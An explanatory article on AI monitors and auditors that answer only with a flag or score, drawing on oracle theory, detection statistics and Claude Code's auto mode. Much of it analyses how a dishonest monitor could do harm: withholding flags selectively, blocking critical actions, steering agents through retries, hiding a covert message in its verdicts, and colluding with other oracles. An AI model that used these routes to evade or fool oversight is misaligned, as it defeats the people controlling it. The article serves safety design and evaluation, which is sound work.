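# AI monitors and auditors that answer only with a flag or a score

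## What a few-bit monitor is and why its answers are kept short

A few-bit monitor is an AI system that watches another AI system and reports only a flag, such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score for how suspicious the behaviour looks. It may read thousands of lines of instructions, commands and results to produce that one word or number. The systems it watches are usually agents, which are AI systems that act by running code, calling software tools or sending messages. Developers already use such monitors. Anthropic, for example, runs a yes/no check before many of the commands that its coding agent, Claude Code, executes.

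Theorists were studying AI systems with restricted output long before today's agents existed. They started with the oracle, an AI system allowed only to answer questions. A few-bit oracle must choose its answer from a short fixed list, such as yes/no or a score from 1 to 10. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂(n) bits. A yes/no answer therefore carries at most 1 bit, a score from 1 to 10 at most about 3.3 bits, and a text of 1,000 letters at most about 4,700 bits.

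Judging seems like an ideal job for an AI system limited to a few bits of output, because "is this action safe?" can be answered with a yes or no, while most useful questions need a longer answer. Yes/no judgement may even be where such systems give the most value for the least risk, but both the value and the risk need testing. The value depends on how often the verdicts are right and what people do with them, and the risk depends on what a dishonest judge could cause just by answering yes or no.

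### An AI that only answers questions

An oracle is appealing because its owners can deny it a network connection, tools and money, and still ask it questions. Yet Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. People ask an oracle questions because they mean to act on the answers, so the answers can affect the world even if the computer is perfectly confined. An oracle with aims of its own could choose answers for their effect on the reader rather than their truth, and a very capable one might persuade its readers to let it out.

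Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke later proposed two designs meant to address that worry, and Armstrong introduced them in a post titled *Oracle paper*. The first, the counterfactual oracle, earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. The second, the low-bandwidth oracle, is the closest thing in theory to a few-bit monitor.

The argument for keeping answers short starts from pessimistic assumptions. Suppose an oracle can produce any text up to some length, and at least one of those texts, m*, would lead its reader to release the oracle. Nobody knows what m* is, but it might be an argument, a threat, or a blueprint with a hidden function. Suppose also that the oracle is clever enough to find m* and always gives the output that brings it the most reward. Once free, it could take control of its own reward and get far more than any honest answer would bring, so it outputs m* whatever the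 question was.

Now suppose the designers write a list of permitted answers in advance, and the oracle can only pick one. If M is the set of all possible texts and A is the permitted list, the design works as long as m* lies outside A. The designers can arrange this without knowing what m* is, because M is enormous, while A has only a handful of entries, which they can think through one at a time. The oracle then gets the most reward by picking the most accurate entry on the list.

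Whether a list of answers is safe depends on the question. "Yes" is a harmless reply to "Will it rain tomorrow?" but a disastrous one to "Should we connect you to the internet?" The designers therefore have to check each answer together with the question, which is hard when the oracle keeps getting new questions.

A short list of permitted answers also fails against an oracle that can plan across many questions. It could accept a poor score today in exchange for release next month, or spread a forbidden message over many permitted answers. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, therefore required both designs to be episodic. In an episodic design, the oracle's reward depends on one answer only, and the oracle receives it before anyone asks the next question.

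Armstrong's example shows how restrictive this rule is. A funder with a million AI safety projects to choose from asks the oracle to name one team, A. The funder then picks another team, B, at random, and rewards the oracle if A has done better than B after a year. The answer carries about 20 bits, and nobody may ask the oracle anything else until the year is over. An agent's monitor, by contrast, may have to answer again within seconds.

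Readers of *Oracle paper* questioned Armstrong's episodic assumption, and one asked whether he was simply assuming that the AI would play nice. He replied that the designers give the oracle its reward, so they can define that reward to be episodic and train the oracle accordingly. His reply explains how the reward can be episodic, but as a commenter on the contest pointed out, showing that a property earns the most reward doesn't show that training will find a system with that property. If a system rewarded only for single answers still came to pursue something longer-term, the list of permitted answers would be the only protection left.

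Even with a well-chosen list of answers, an oracle can still influence events. Armstrong conceded that a low-bandwidth oracle makes self-confirming predictions, since naming a team for funding helps that team succeed. He accepted this because choosing among a few answers gives the oracle little ability to manipulate the outcome. Another commenter pointed out that if one of the options would stop a hostile AI that would otherwise give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle will recommend a different option.

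### From oracle to judge

A monitor is an oracle whose question the designers have fixed permanently. The question is always some version of "is this action safe?", asked about an agent's behaviour, and the answer is a flag or a score. A flag is a one-bit signal that the monitor judges an action unsafe. A suspicion score is the monitor's numerical estimate of the probability that the agent has misbehaved. Fixing the question largely removes the catch about pairs, because a yes/no monitor has only two possible answers and the designers can decide beforehand what each will trigger.

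Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, give a compact formal version. The agent's run produces a trajectory,

T = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₙ, oₙ)),

where each a is an action the agent took with a tool and each o is the output that came back. The monitor M receives the user's task x and some view of the trajectory, T′, and returns a suspicion score s = M(x, T′). The prime on T′ is there because the monitor need not see everything; designers often withhold part of the record on purpose. Their monitors give scores from 0 to 100, which in whole numbers comes to less than 7 bits.

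The formula obscures a large difference from oracle theory. Armstrong and O'Rorke distrust the system that answers, whereas Ben-Levi and colleagues assume that the monitor is aligned and reliable, and distrust the agent it watches. Much of the experimental work on monitoring shares their assumption, so its results show how well an honest monitor can spot misbehaviour but give little evidence about what a dishonest one might do. Oracle theory becomes relevant once developers can no longer assume the monitor is honest, for instance because it is a copy of the model it watches.

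Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the most detailed account of a monitor in daily use. Claude Code used to ask users to approve risky commands, and they accepted 93% of the requests, many no doubt without much thought. Auto mode hands the approvals to a second AI model. Before a command runs, that model emits a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. If the token is "yes", the model reviews the same material again, reasoning in writing, and decides whether to uphold the block. Only the first stage is strictly a few-bit monitor, because the second produces prose. When the second stage upholds a block, the agent receives the reason along with the refusal.

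A monitor judges individual actions or trajectories while a system is in use, whereas an auditor gives a verdict on a whole model or deployment, usually before release or at intervals. *AuditBench* (2026) describes alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Its test bed has 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator questions a model over several turns, then predicts its hidden behaviour. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), Marks and colleagues used their auditing agents on a real product, in the pre-release testing of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

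A single answer matters much more from an auditor than from a monitor. A monitor may answer a million times a month, mostly about minor things, so its quality is measured by its error rates. An auditor may answer only once, and the decision to release a model may depend on that answer. An auditor can also take the time to set up new tests, while a monitor that guards live commands must quickly judge whatever the agent has just done.

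### Why the answer is short

Oracle theorists keep answers short to limit manipulation. In a written report, an untrustworthy judge can select evidence, reassure the reader, or argue for a conclusion that suits it. With a single bit, it can only choose which of two answers to give. But the reader then gets no explanation, so a flag looks the same whether the judge found a real theft of passwords or misread a routine backup.

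Developers mostly keep the answers short so that software can act on them. A program can't do much with a paragraph of qualified concern, but it can run a command on "no" and hold it on "yes". OpenAI has built a monitor for its long-running agents that can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Short answers also take little compute to generate. In Anthropic's system, the first stage outputs one token for each action it checks, and the system produces written reasoning only when that token is "yes".

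However, automation alone does not limit how much the judge can write, as long as a program can find the verdict at the end. A developer who wants short answers only so that software can read them may well pass the judge's reasoning on to people or to the agent, as Anthropic does with its refusals. The verdict is then still one bit, but the system lacks the protection against manipulation that a one-bit answer was supposed to provide.

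The remaining reason for short answers is to protect the secrets of the party under inspection. In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), an AI auditor reads a company's private code and tells an outsider only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so the outsider learns whether the code has some property without seeing the code. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes the same kind of limit for a model that takes in two parties' private numbers and may reply only "first" or "second". Both schemes assume that everyone trusts the AI judge, and they keep its answers short to limit what the reader can learn. This is nearly the reverse of the oracle theorist's situation, where the AI itself is distrusted. A system that keeps secrets well may therefore still be a poor defence against a dishonest judge.

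### The terms of detection, on one example

Suppose an agent performs 1,000,000 actions in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all actions that are harmful before any monitoring | 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01% |
| True positive rate | The share of harmful actions that the monitor flags | 90% |
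| False positive rate | The share of harmless actions that the monitor flags | 1% |
| Threshold | The score above which the monitor flags an action | The score that 1% of harmless actions exceed |

Axelsson (1999) gave a similar, earlier example from computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small installation that each day produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. His base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, a fifth of the one above. He defined the true positive rate as P(A|I), the probability of an alarm (A) given an intrusion (I), and the false positive rate as P(A|¬I), the probability of an alarm given no intrusion. P(A|I) is easily confused with P(I|A), the probability that an alarm points to a real intrusion, which is what the person responding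 to the alarm cares about.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the monitor catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones. Axelsson illustrates this with a rule that calls anything with a large red nose a clown, which catches every clown but also Rudolph the reindeer. Designers often first decide how many false alarms they can tolerate, then set the threshold to match. Ben-Levi and colleagues ran their monitors over 620 harmless trajectories and set the threshold at a 5% false positive rate, so about 31 of the 620 scored above it. They then counted how many harmful trajectories scored above the same threshold.

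Anthropic's figures suggest that a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% are about right for current systems. On 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the full auto mode pipeline had a false positive rate of 0.4%, against 8.5% for the single-token stage alone. The pipeline missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, a true positive rate of 83%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the system blocked 89% of the plainly dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers, who themselves caught 13.6%. A monitor's true positive rate also depends on which harmful actions it is tested on, so neither 83% nor 89% should be treated as a fixed property of the monitor. And with only 52 cases, a handful of different outcomes would move the 83% noticeably.

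The base rate is the least certain of the four numbers. A developer can measure the true positive rate on collected or staged harmful actions, and estimate the false positive rate on ordinary traffic. But to measure the base rate, the developer would have to find every harmful action in that traffic, including those that all the monitors missed. Axelsson called his starting probabilities subjective, and the figure of 100 harmful actions in a million is a similar assumption.

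## How much harm a dishonest monitor could do through its answers

The error rates in the running example are for a monitor that makes honest mistakes. A dishonest monitor would choose its verdicts for their effects, and it could be just as accurate as an honest one on every action it had no interest in. Suppose the monitor is very capable and has aims of its own. It can predict how the agent and the developers will react to each verdict, and the attempt to make it care about one answer at a time (episodic reward) has failed. It can still only choose between "safe" and "unsafe", or between the numbers on a scale. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) are just as pessimistic in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They treat their oracle as arbitrarily intelligent, reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case will also be safe in easier ones.

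### The worst answer on a short list

Imagine replacing the monitor with a die that picks one of the n permitted answers at random, and let q be the probability that disaster follows. If answer i leads to disaster with probability qᵢ, then

q = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n.

No qᵢ is negative, so none can exceed their sum, nq. The probability of disaster is therefore at most nq, even if the monitor picks the worst answer on the list.

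If a random verdict would lead to disaster one time in ten million, a dishonest yes/no monitor can raise that to at most two in ten million. A monitor that gives scores from 1 to 10 can raise it to at most one in a million, and only if all the danger lies in a single score. The bound is the random risk multiplied by the number of possible answers, so it is useless for a text of 1,000 letters, which has 26¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Answers count separately only if different things can happen next. A score from 1 to 100 therefore counts as only two answers if software compares it with a threshold and nobody else sees it.

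The same arithmetic appears in Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, which are AI systems that pick at random from the best few per cent of their options instead of always taking the best one. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor showed that the expected harm from picking from the top 10% of actions is at most 10 times that of picking from the whole range, and at most 100 times for the top 1%. A monitor that picks whichever of n answers suits it best is picking from the top 1/n.

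The monitor's bound depends heavily on q, just as quantilizers depend heavily on the range of actions they draw from. Suppose the agent's next command would wipe a company's records. A monitor that answered by coin flip would let the command through half the time, so q is 1/2. Then n × q is 1, and the bound doesn't limit the probability of that harm.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the monitor's bound likewise weakens with repeated verdicts. A series of k yes/no verdicts is equivalent to one answer chosen from 2ᵏ options, so after 20 verdicts the factor grows from 2 to 1,048,576. If a monitor judges every action of an agent that performs a million a month, it gives 20 verdicts in under a minute.

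Giving a monitor only a few possible answers doesn't limit how large the consequences of each answer can be. The post *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* argues that there is no upper limit on how much control a little information can give, since anyone who knows a short bank password can move a fortune. A commenter objected that a switch only chooses between two futures, and that whoever built the switch had already done most of the narrowing to those two. Both points are relevant to monitors. A flag that holds back one command and a flag that shuts down a hospital's computers each carry one bit, and the developers decide what each flag triggers.

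### Blocking an action and dropping it

Many monitors can do only one thing to an action, which is stop it. Suppose the agent would take some harmful action h with probability P(h) if it had no monitor. With a monitor, h happens only if the agent proposes it and the monitor passes it, so

P(h happens) = P(h) × P(pass | h) ≤ P(h).

If software drops each action the monitor blocks and nothing else changes, the monitor cannot make any harmful action more likely than it would be with no monitor. The most it can do is let a harmful action through. This is true whatever the monitor's goals are and however intelligent it is.

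The condition that nothing else changes is hard to meet when the agent takes many actions in a row. An agent that notices a missing result will usually try something else, which it might never have done without the block. The bound extends to a whole run if the first block ends the run, because the monitor can then only cut the run short.

Blocking a needed action can still do harm. Suppose an agent is moving a database and proposes to copy it, then delete the original. If the monitor blocks the copying but passes the deletion, the deletion is no more likely than before, but now it destroys the only copy. Ending the run at the first block would prevent this loss, but it wouldn't help if the blocked action were a security update or a command to shut down another AI system that was misbehaving. A commenter on *Contest* imagined the same kind of harm, in which an oracle steers people away from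 the one option that would stop a hostile AI.

How much harm a block can do depends on the agent's job. An agent that tidies up code can usually wait until a person looks into the block. If an agent runs something that people rely on from minute to minute, blocking it at the wrong moment could be as dangerous as a badly timed action by the agent itself.

### Letting the agent try again

An agent that gives up at every false alarm isn't much use, so developers often let it propose a different action after the monitor flags one. This lets a dishonest monitor reject one proposal after another until the agent happens to make one that serves the monitor's goals.

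Suppose each try independently produces a certain outcome with probability p, and the agent may try again up to m times, which makes m + 1 tries in all. The monitor's best strategy is to block everything until the outcome turns up. The probability that it turns up at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^(m+1) ≤ (m + 1)p,

because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If p is one in a million and m is 3, the outcome's probability rises to at most four in a million. (The exact figure is lower by about six in a trillion.) The monitor has made the outcome four times as likely, and it is still very rare.

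That factor of four applies to one decision. If an outcome depends on ten particular choices in a row and the agent gets three retries at each, the factor can reach 4¹⁰, or about a million. Developers can avoid most of this increase by allowing only three retries in the whole run. There are 286 ways to spread up to three retries over ten steps, and each gives the monitor one chance to get the outcome, so the factor is at most 286.

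All of these figures assume that the monitor's answers don't affect what the agent tries, so that after a block the agent draws its second proposal from the same distribution as its first. Real agents do learn from blocks, and Anthropic's system tells the agent why it refused. Even a bare "no" gives the agent some information, which can add up over many answers. In the game Twenty Questions, 20 yes/no answers are enough to single out one object among a million.

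In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how much such hints can help a language model. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem, asked a larger one, Claude Opus, ten yes/no questions about its attempt, and then revised it. The ten answers closed between 23% and 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones.

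Much of that gain had little to do with Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on many of the tests. Among school-level word problems that Haiku had at first got wrong and a larger model had got right, it corrected 23.3% with Opus's answers and 19.1% with its own. On problems from a mathematics competition, its own answers worked better, at 10.8% against 6.9%. The project's companion post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), reports that in 31% of the successful cases Opus had answered yes to every question. Increasing the number of questions from 10 to 100 brought only small and inconsistent gains, apparently because Haiku wasn't asking the right questions.

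An agent that treats blocks as hints could exceed the (m + 1)p bound, but a handful of yes/no answers seems to steer a model only modestly unless the model asks good questions. The evidence is indirect because Opus was trying to help, and the experiment did not include a monitor trying to steer the model toward a goal of its own.

### Why a low flag rate is no guarantee

A monitor that flags only 1% of actions can still interfere enough to matter, because the 1% is an average. Over a million actions, the monitor has about 10,000 flags and can choose where to use them. If it instead flagged 1% of proposals in every situation, it would interfere too seldom to matter much, and retries would give it almost no extra influence.

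Suppose one action in the month is critical, such as installing an urgent security update. If the monitor is certain to block that action and behaves normally the rest of the time, the probability of a block on the critical action rises from 1% to 100%, while the average flag rate rises from 1% to at most 1.0001%. Chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about 100 flags, so nobody would notice one more. If a blocked action can be proposed again, the monitor could block three proposals in a row in that one situation and the average would still hardly change.

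*When to use quantilization*, a post on Taylor's theorems, explains that if a strategy puts much more weight on some action than ordinary behaviour does, there is no good guarantee about the result, because all of the hidden loss might lie in that action. Cryptographers know a similar problem. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, repeats an example of a system that keeps seven eighths of a secret hidden on average, which sounds fairly secure, but reveals the whole secret to an attacker one time in eight.

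A limit will therefore hold in the critical situation only if it applies to each situation separately, as the cap of m retries does and a monthly average can't.

### A month of verdicts added up

A monitor could also use its verdicts as a code. If it flags 1% of actions, each verdict carries on average at most

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The figure of 0.08 bits per action is far below 1 bit because readers already expect nearly all the verdicts to be "safe". Rinberg and colleagues make the same point about an answer that is "yes" 80% of the time, which carries 0.72 bits. Over the million actions in the running example, 0.08 bits per action adds up to about 80,800 bits, or 10 kilobytes.

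The 10-kilobyte figure is again based on an average, and a monitor that could flag as often as it liked could send 125 kilobytes. A worst-case limit depends on the number of different sequences of verdicts a reader might see. Mestel proved that in a deterministic system the leak cannot exceed the logarithm of that number, even over many rounds of interaction. So if software caps flags at 10,000 a month, the limit is about 10 kilobytes whatever the monitor does.

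The total can also grow much more slowly. Mestel showed that in deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states, the amount of information that flows grows either in proportion to the length of the interaction or only with its logarithm, and suggested thinking of the first case as dangerous and the second as safe. A monitor that judges every action is in the dangerous case. If the run ended at the first flag, the reader would learn only which of the million actions was flagged, if any, and the whole month's verdicts would carry about 20 bits.

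Ten kilobytes is a lot for some purposes and almost nothing for others:

| What the monitor might send | Size | Time needed in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | A little over 2 hours |
| A letter of about 1,700 words | 10 kilobytes | 1 month |
| A small add-on that adapts a model to one task | 100 megabytes | About 800 years |
| The weights of a leading model | 1 terabyte | About 8 million years |

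The sizes in the last two rows are rough estimates from *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, where a commenter put the weights of leading models at 1 to 10 terabytes. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever steals them can run the model. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that they are very large files, unlike most other things a defender wants to keep secret. A cap on outgoing data might therefore protect them even from an attacker who had taken over the servers. A monitor's verdicts would fit under any such cap, but they carry far too little data to be a practical way of stealing weights.

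The cap does not stop a monitor from leaking keys or letters. Moskowitz and Kang, in *Covert Channels*, argue that a hidden channel's capacity is not enough to judge how vulnerable it makes a system, and they propose adding a "small message criterion". Such a criterion might be useful because even a very slow channel can leak a 256-bit key in an afternoon. The letter could also be longer than the table suggests. Language models can compress some kinds of text to about a tenth of its size, so a reader with the right software might recover some 17,000 words from the month's verdicts.

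Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing the oracle only shorter ones. One verdict is shorter than any plausible estimate, but a month of verdicts adds up to a message that may be long enough to do harm.

A message has no effect until someone reads it, however. Software that passes or drops actions doesn't decode messages, and developers can show people the monthly totals instead of the raw sequence of answers. It is harder to hide the sequence from the agent, because it can tell which of its own actions failed. A monitor with good accuracy could still be sending a message, since the 10,000 false alarms in the running example are more than enough to encode one.

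### Combining answers that are safe on their own

Splitting a long answer among several oracles can be unsafe even if each oracle's part is safe by itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a developer who is confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. The developer asks one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle picks from 32 safe messages, but together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, which the developer has not checked. If one combination would persuade its reader to release both oracles, each oracle can supply its half.

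The arrangement is safe if the developer can check whether the first half of the answer is correct before asking for the second. The developer then runs the first oracle, rewards it and shuts it down before starting the other. If the developer can judge only the complete answer, both oracles have a reason to cooperate on a dangerous one. They may not need to communicate if each can work out what the other will say.

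Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a single oracle that cares about its reward over many questions is in much the same position as many oracles with one question each. So the problem applies to one monitor that judges a million actions as well as to a panel of monitors. When an agent acts 23 times a minute, developers have no time to settle each verdict before the next.

When several monitors review the same action, software can combine their verdicts before anyone sees them, using a fixed rule such as "block if any of the three monitors flags". People outside the panel then receive one bit per action, however many monitors took part. This works only if the individual votes also stay private, because a log of them would reveal the extra bits.

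### Asking for a program one bit at a time

A common objection to yes/no oracles is that, given enough questions, they can deliver anything an unrestricted oracle could. A computer program, for example, is a string of ones and zeros, so someone who wants a dangerous program can ask "Is its first bit a 1?" and then ask about each remaining bit.

The objection is correct for a general-purpose oracle. Getting a 10-kilobyte program this way takes 80,000 questions, which software can ask quickly. The users don't have to be malicious either, because an oracle they have come to trust could gradually lead them to ask about a procedure whose purpose they don't understand.

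A monitor is much less exposed, because its developers fixed the question in advance. It is asked only whether an action is safe, never about the bits of a program, so a truthful reply contains information only about that action. Rinberg and colleagues got useful work out of ten bits because the model that needed help chose the questions, and they note in their companion post that yes/no answers are of little use to a model that doesn't know what to ask.

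Fixing the wording of the question protects against curious or malicious users of an honest monitor, but not against a dishonest monitor, which can ignore the question and send any bits it chooses. An agent cooperating with the monitor would also have some choice over what it asked, because the developers write the question but the agent supplies the action. The only remaining protection against a dishonest monitor with a willing reader is the limit of about 10 kilobytes a month.

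### Silence and false reassurance

None of these limits stops a dishonest monitor from approving a harmful action, since it only has to answer "safe". A monitor that always answers "safe" sends zero bits of information, so it is as restricted as a monitor can be by that measure, yet it lets every harmful action through.

Missing flags are also hard to notice in the monthly total. In the running example, the honest monitor raises 10,089 flags in the month, 90 of them on harmful actions. A dishonest monitor that flagged none of the 100 harmful actions but otherwise gave the same answers would raise 9,999. Tests with known harmful actions can expose a monitor that never flags them, but a monitor that withholds only one flag, on the action most important to its goals, is much harder to catch.

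The bound for dropped actions implies that a silent monitor is no worse than no monitor, provided people otherwise act the same. But once people have a monitor, they usually stop reading the commands and give the agent work they wouldn't have dared to give it before.

Suppose that before the monitor was installed, users approved each command themselves and caught 14 of the month's 100 harmful actions, about the share that the paid testers caught in Anthropic's study. The developer then installs a monitor that is supposed to catch 90% of harmful actions, stops asking users for approval, and gives the agent eight times as much work of the same kind. The agent now attempts 800 harmful actions a month. If the monitor is honest, 80 of them go ahead, slightly fewer than the 86 before, despite the extra work. If the monitor flags nothing, all 800 go ahead.

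People let an agent do more work with a monitor than anyone would allow without one. A dishonest monitor can therefore do harm even if it makes no single action more likely than if the same agent did the same work unwatched. An auditor can do the same damage with a single false "pass" if a developer releases a model because of it.

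## How many bits the answer needs: yes/no against a graded score

Short answers limit what a dishonest monitor can do, but they may also leave out information that an honest monitor could have given. How much the lost information matters depends on what the developers do with the answer. If their software can only block an action or let it through, one bit is enough, provided the monitor sets the threshold between "safe" and "unsafe" correctly.

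### Where the line belongs

Suppose an action is harmful with probability p, a false alarm costs C, and a missed harm costs H. Blocking the action costs (1 − p)C on average, because a block is a mistake only if the action is harmless. Letting it through costs pH on average. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H).

If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any action whose probability of harm is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. That includes an action with a 99.8% chance of being harmless.

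Medical researchers use the same rule. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was 20% or more, but not if it was lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) is 20%.

In the running example, the monitor flags 90 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so a flagged action has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful. That is nine times the 0.1% line, so blocking it is right even though 99% of the flags are false alarms. The 9,999 false alarms are as bad as 10 missed harms, while blocking the flagged actions prevents 90. But if a missed harm were only 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the line would be at 9%, and the developer would do better to ignore the flags.

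If a developer asks a language model whether an action is unsafe, without saying how bad each kind of mistake would be, the model probably won't set its threshold for answering yes at a 0.1% chance that the action is unsafe. People tend to answer yes when they think yes is more likely than no, which is the right threshold only if a false alarm is as bad as a missed unsafe action. A model trained on human writing may well do the same.

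The base rate also matters if the monitor's answer reflects how suspicious an action looks and not its actual probability of harm. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best decision rule depends on a single ratio, which for a monitor is the base rate of harmful actions times H, divided by the base rate of harmless actions times C. In the running example, with H = 1,000C, the ratio is about 0.1, so a flag justifies a block only if it is at least 10 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. The monitor's flag is 90 times as common, so it justifies a block. If harmful actions became ten times rarer, the flag would have to be 100 times as common, and it would no longer justify a block.

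### When the line has to move

A one-bit answer is not enough when someone other than the monitor sets the threshold for flagging, or when that threshold changes. Suppose people normally review every flagged action but now have time for only half of the 10,089 flags. Without scores, they can only choose half at random, and they will see about 45 of the 90 harmful actions among them. If each flag comes with a score, they can review the highest-scoring half, which should contain more of the harmful actions.

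In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) analyse this kind of fixed review budget and show that only the order of the scores affects which cases get reviewed. A score used this way doesn't have to be an accurate probability, although the C/(C + H) rule does require one.

Developers could instead keep asking for a yes or no and describe in the monitor's instructions how serious each kind of error is, but monitors can be hard to adjust this way. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeatedly edited the instructions of monitors that looked for scheming, in which agents covertly pursue their own goals. They described a "Whack-a-Mole" dynamic in which correcting one kind of error often produced another, because an instruction such as "be more suspicious of file deletions" made the monitor more suspicious of everything.

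Training isn't a dependable way to move the threshold between yes and no either. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that changing the balance of positive and negative training examples has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce. Changing a threshold in software is much simpler, and it is easy to calculate in advance which past scores the new threshold would flag.

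### One bit or a badly placed line?

Storf and colleagues also compared answer formats directly. They gave monitors AI-written trajectories, half of them showing scheming, and varied only the form of the answer. Their measure was partial AUROC, which averages the true positive rate over false positive rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.1. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the monitor, the results were:

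| Form of the answer | Possible values | Most bits it can carry | Partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | 2 | 1 | 0.269 |
| Average of five yes/no answers | 6 | 2.6 | 0.495 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.905 |
| Score from 1 to 100 | 100 | 6.6 | About the same as 1 to 10 |

Storf and colleagues chose the ten-point scale partly because models asked for a score out of 100 tend to answer in multiples of 5. They attribute the poor yes/no result to allowing only two answers, which forces a hard decision and discards the monitor's uncertainty.

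This looks like strong evidence against one-bit answers, but the measure itself may account for much of the gap. A yes/no monitor has only one false positive rate, f, and one true positive rate, t. To give it a result at a lower false positive rate, the calculation in effect ignores some of its flags at random, which lowers both rates in proportion. If f is above 20%, the whole of the range that counts has to be filled in this way. The true positive rate at a false positive rate of x is then (t/f)x, and its average for x between 0 and 0.2 is

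0.1 × t/f.

A result of 0.27 therefore fits a monitor that catches 95% of the scheming trajectories but also flags 35% of the harmless ones. Such a monitor would correctly classify 80% of the trajectories in a set that is half scheming. It scores badly on partial AUROC because that measure ignores everything above a 20% false positive rate, and the monitor's line is far too low below that rate.

A monitor that makes the opposite mistake, flagging 1% of harmless trajectories but catching only 20% of harmful ones, also gets 0.27. One that flags 5% of harmless trajectories and catches 90% of harmful ones gets 0.79, still using a single bit.

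The result for five averaged yes/no answers also suggests that the number of bits isn't the main problem. The average has six possible values, not many fewer than ten, yet its partial AUROC was far below that of the ten-point scale. This is probably because the model mostly gave the same answer when asked the same question five times.

None of this proves that yes/no flags with a well-chosen threshold would have done as well as the scores. Asking for a number may also lead the model to weigh the evidence differently than asking for a yes or no. A direct test would be to convert the ten-point scores into flags, using one threshold chosen on separate data, and measure those flags in the same way.

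### How much moving the line could recover

Gulati and Wunder's results allow a rough estimate of how much a better cutoff between yes and no would help. They had three small open models solve mathematics problems from the GSM8K and MATH test sets and then judge their own answers. For each judgement, they compared the model's yes or no with the probability it had assigned to "yes" before choosing.

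The measure was ordinary AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For a yes/no verdict, this equals the average of the share of correct answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects.

The last column below estimates how well each judge could do with a yes/no verdict if its cutoff were in the best place. The estimate assumes that the scores of correct and wrong answers can be rescaled into two bell curves of equal width. It equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(A)/√2), where A is the AUROC of the probabilities and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

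| Judge and test set | Yes/no verdict | Probability of "yes" | Estimate for the best yes/no line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.64 |

On this estimate, moving the line would close more than 60% of the gap in five of the six cases and 44% in the sixth. The rest of the gap comes from being able to use many different lines, which doesn't help a developer who will use only one. The models were small and judged mathematics rather than agents' actions, so the proportions may not carry over to monitors.

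The probability of "yes" also has problems as a suspicion score. Llama's probability was within 0.02 of either 0 or 1 for 68% of its MATH answers, although a correct answer got a higher probability than a wrong one only 70% of the time. The probabilities are somewhat useful for ranking answers, but a developer would have to correct them before comparing them with C/(C + H).

The method also depends on the judge starting its reply with the verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied judges that had to pick the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges began with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. In those cases, forcing a verdict from the first token mostly returned whichever response came first. Swapping the order of the two responses flipped the forced verdict for 89.7% of the pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge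 could write before answering.

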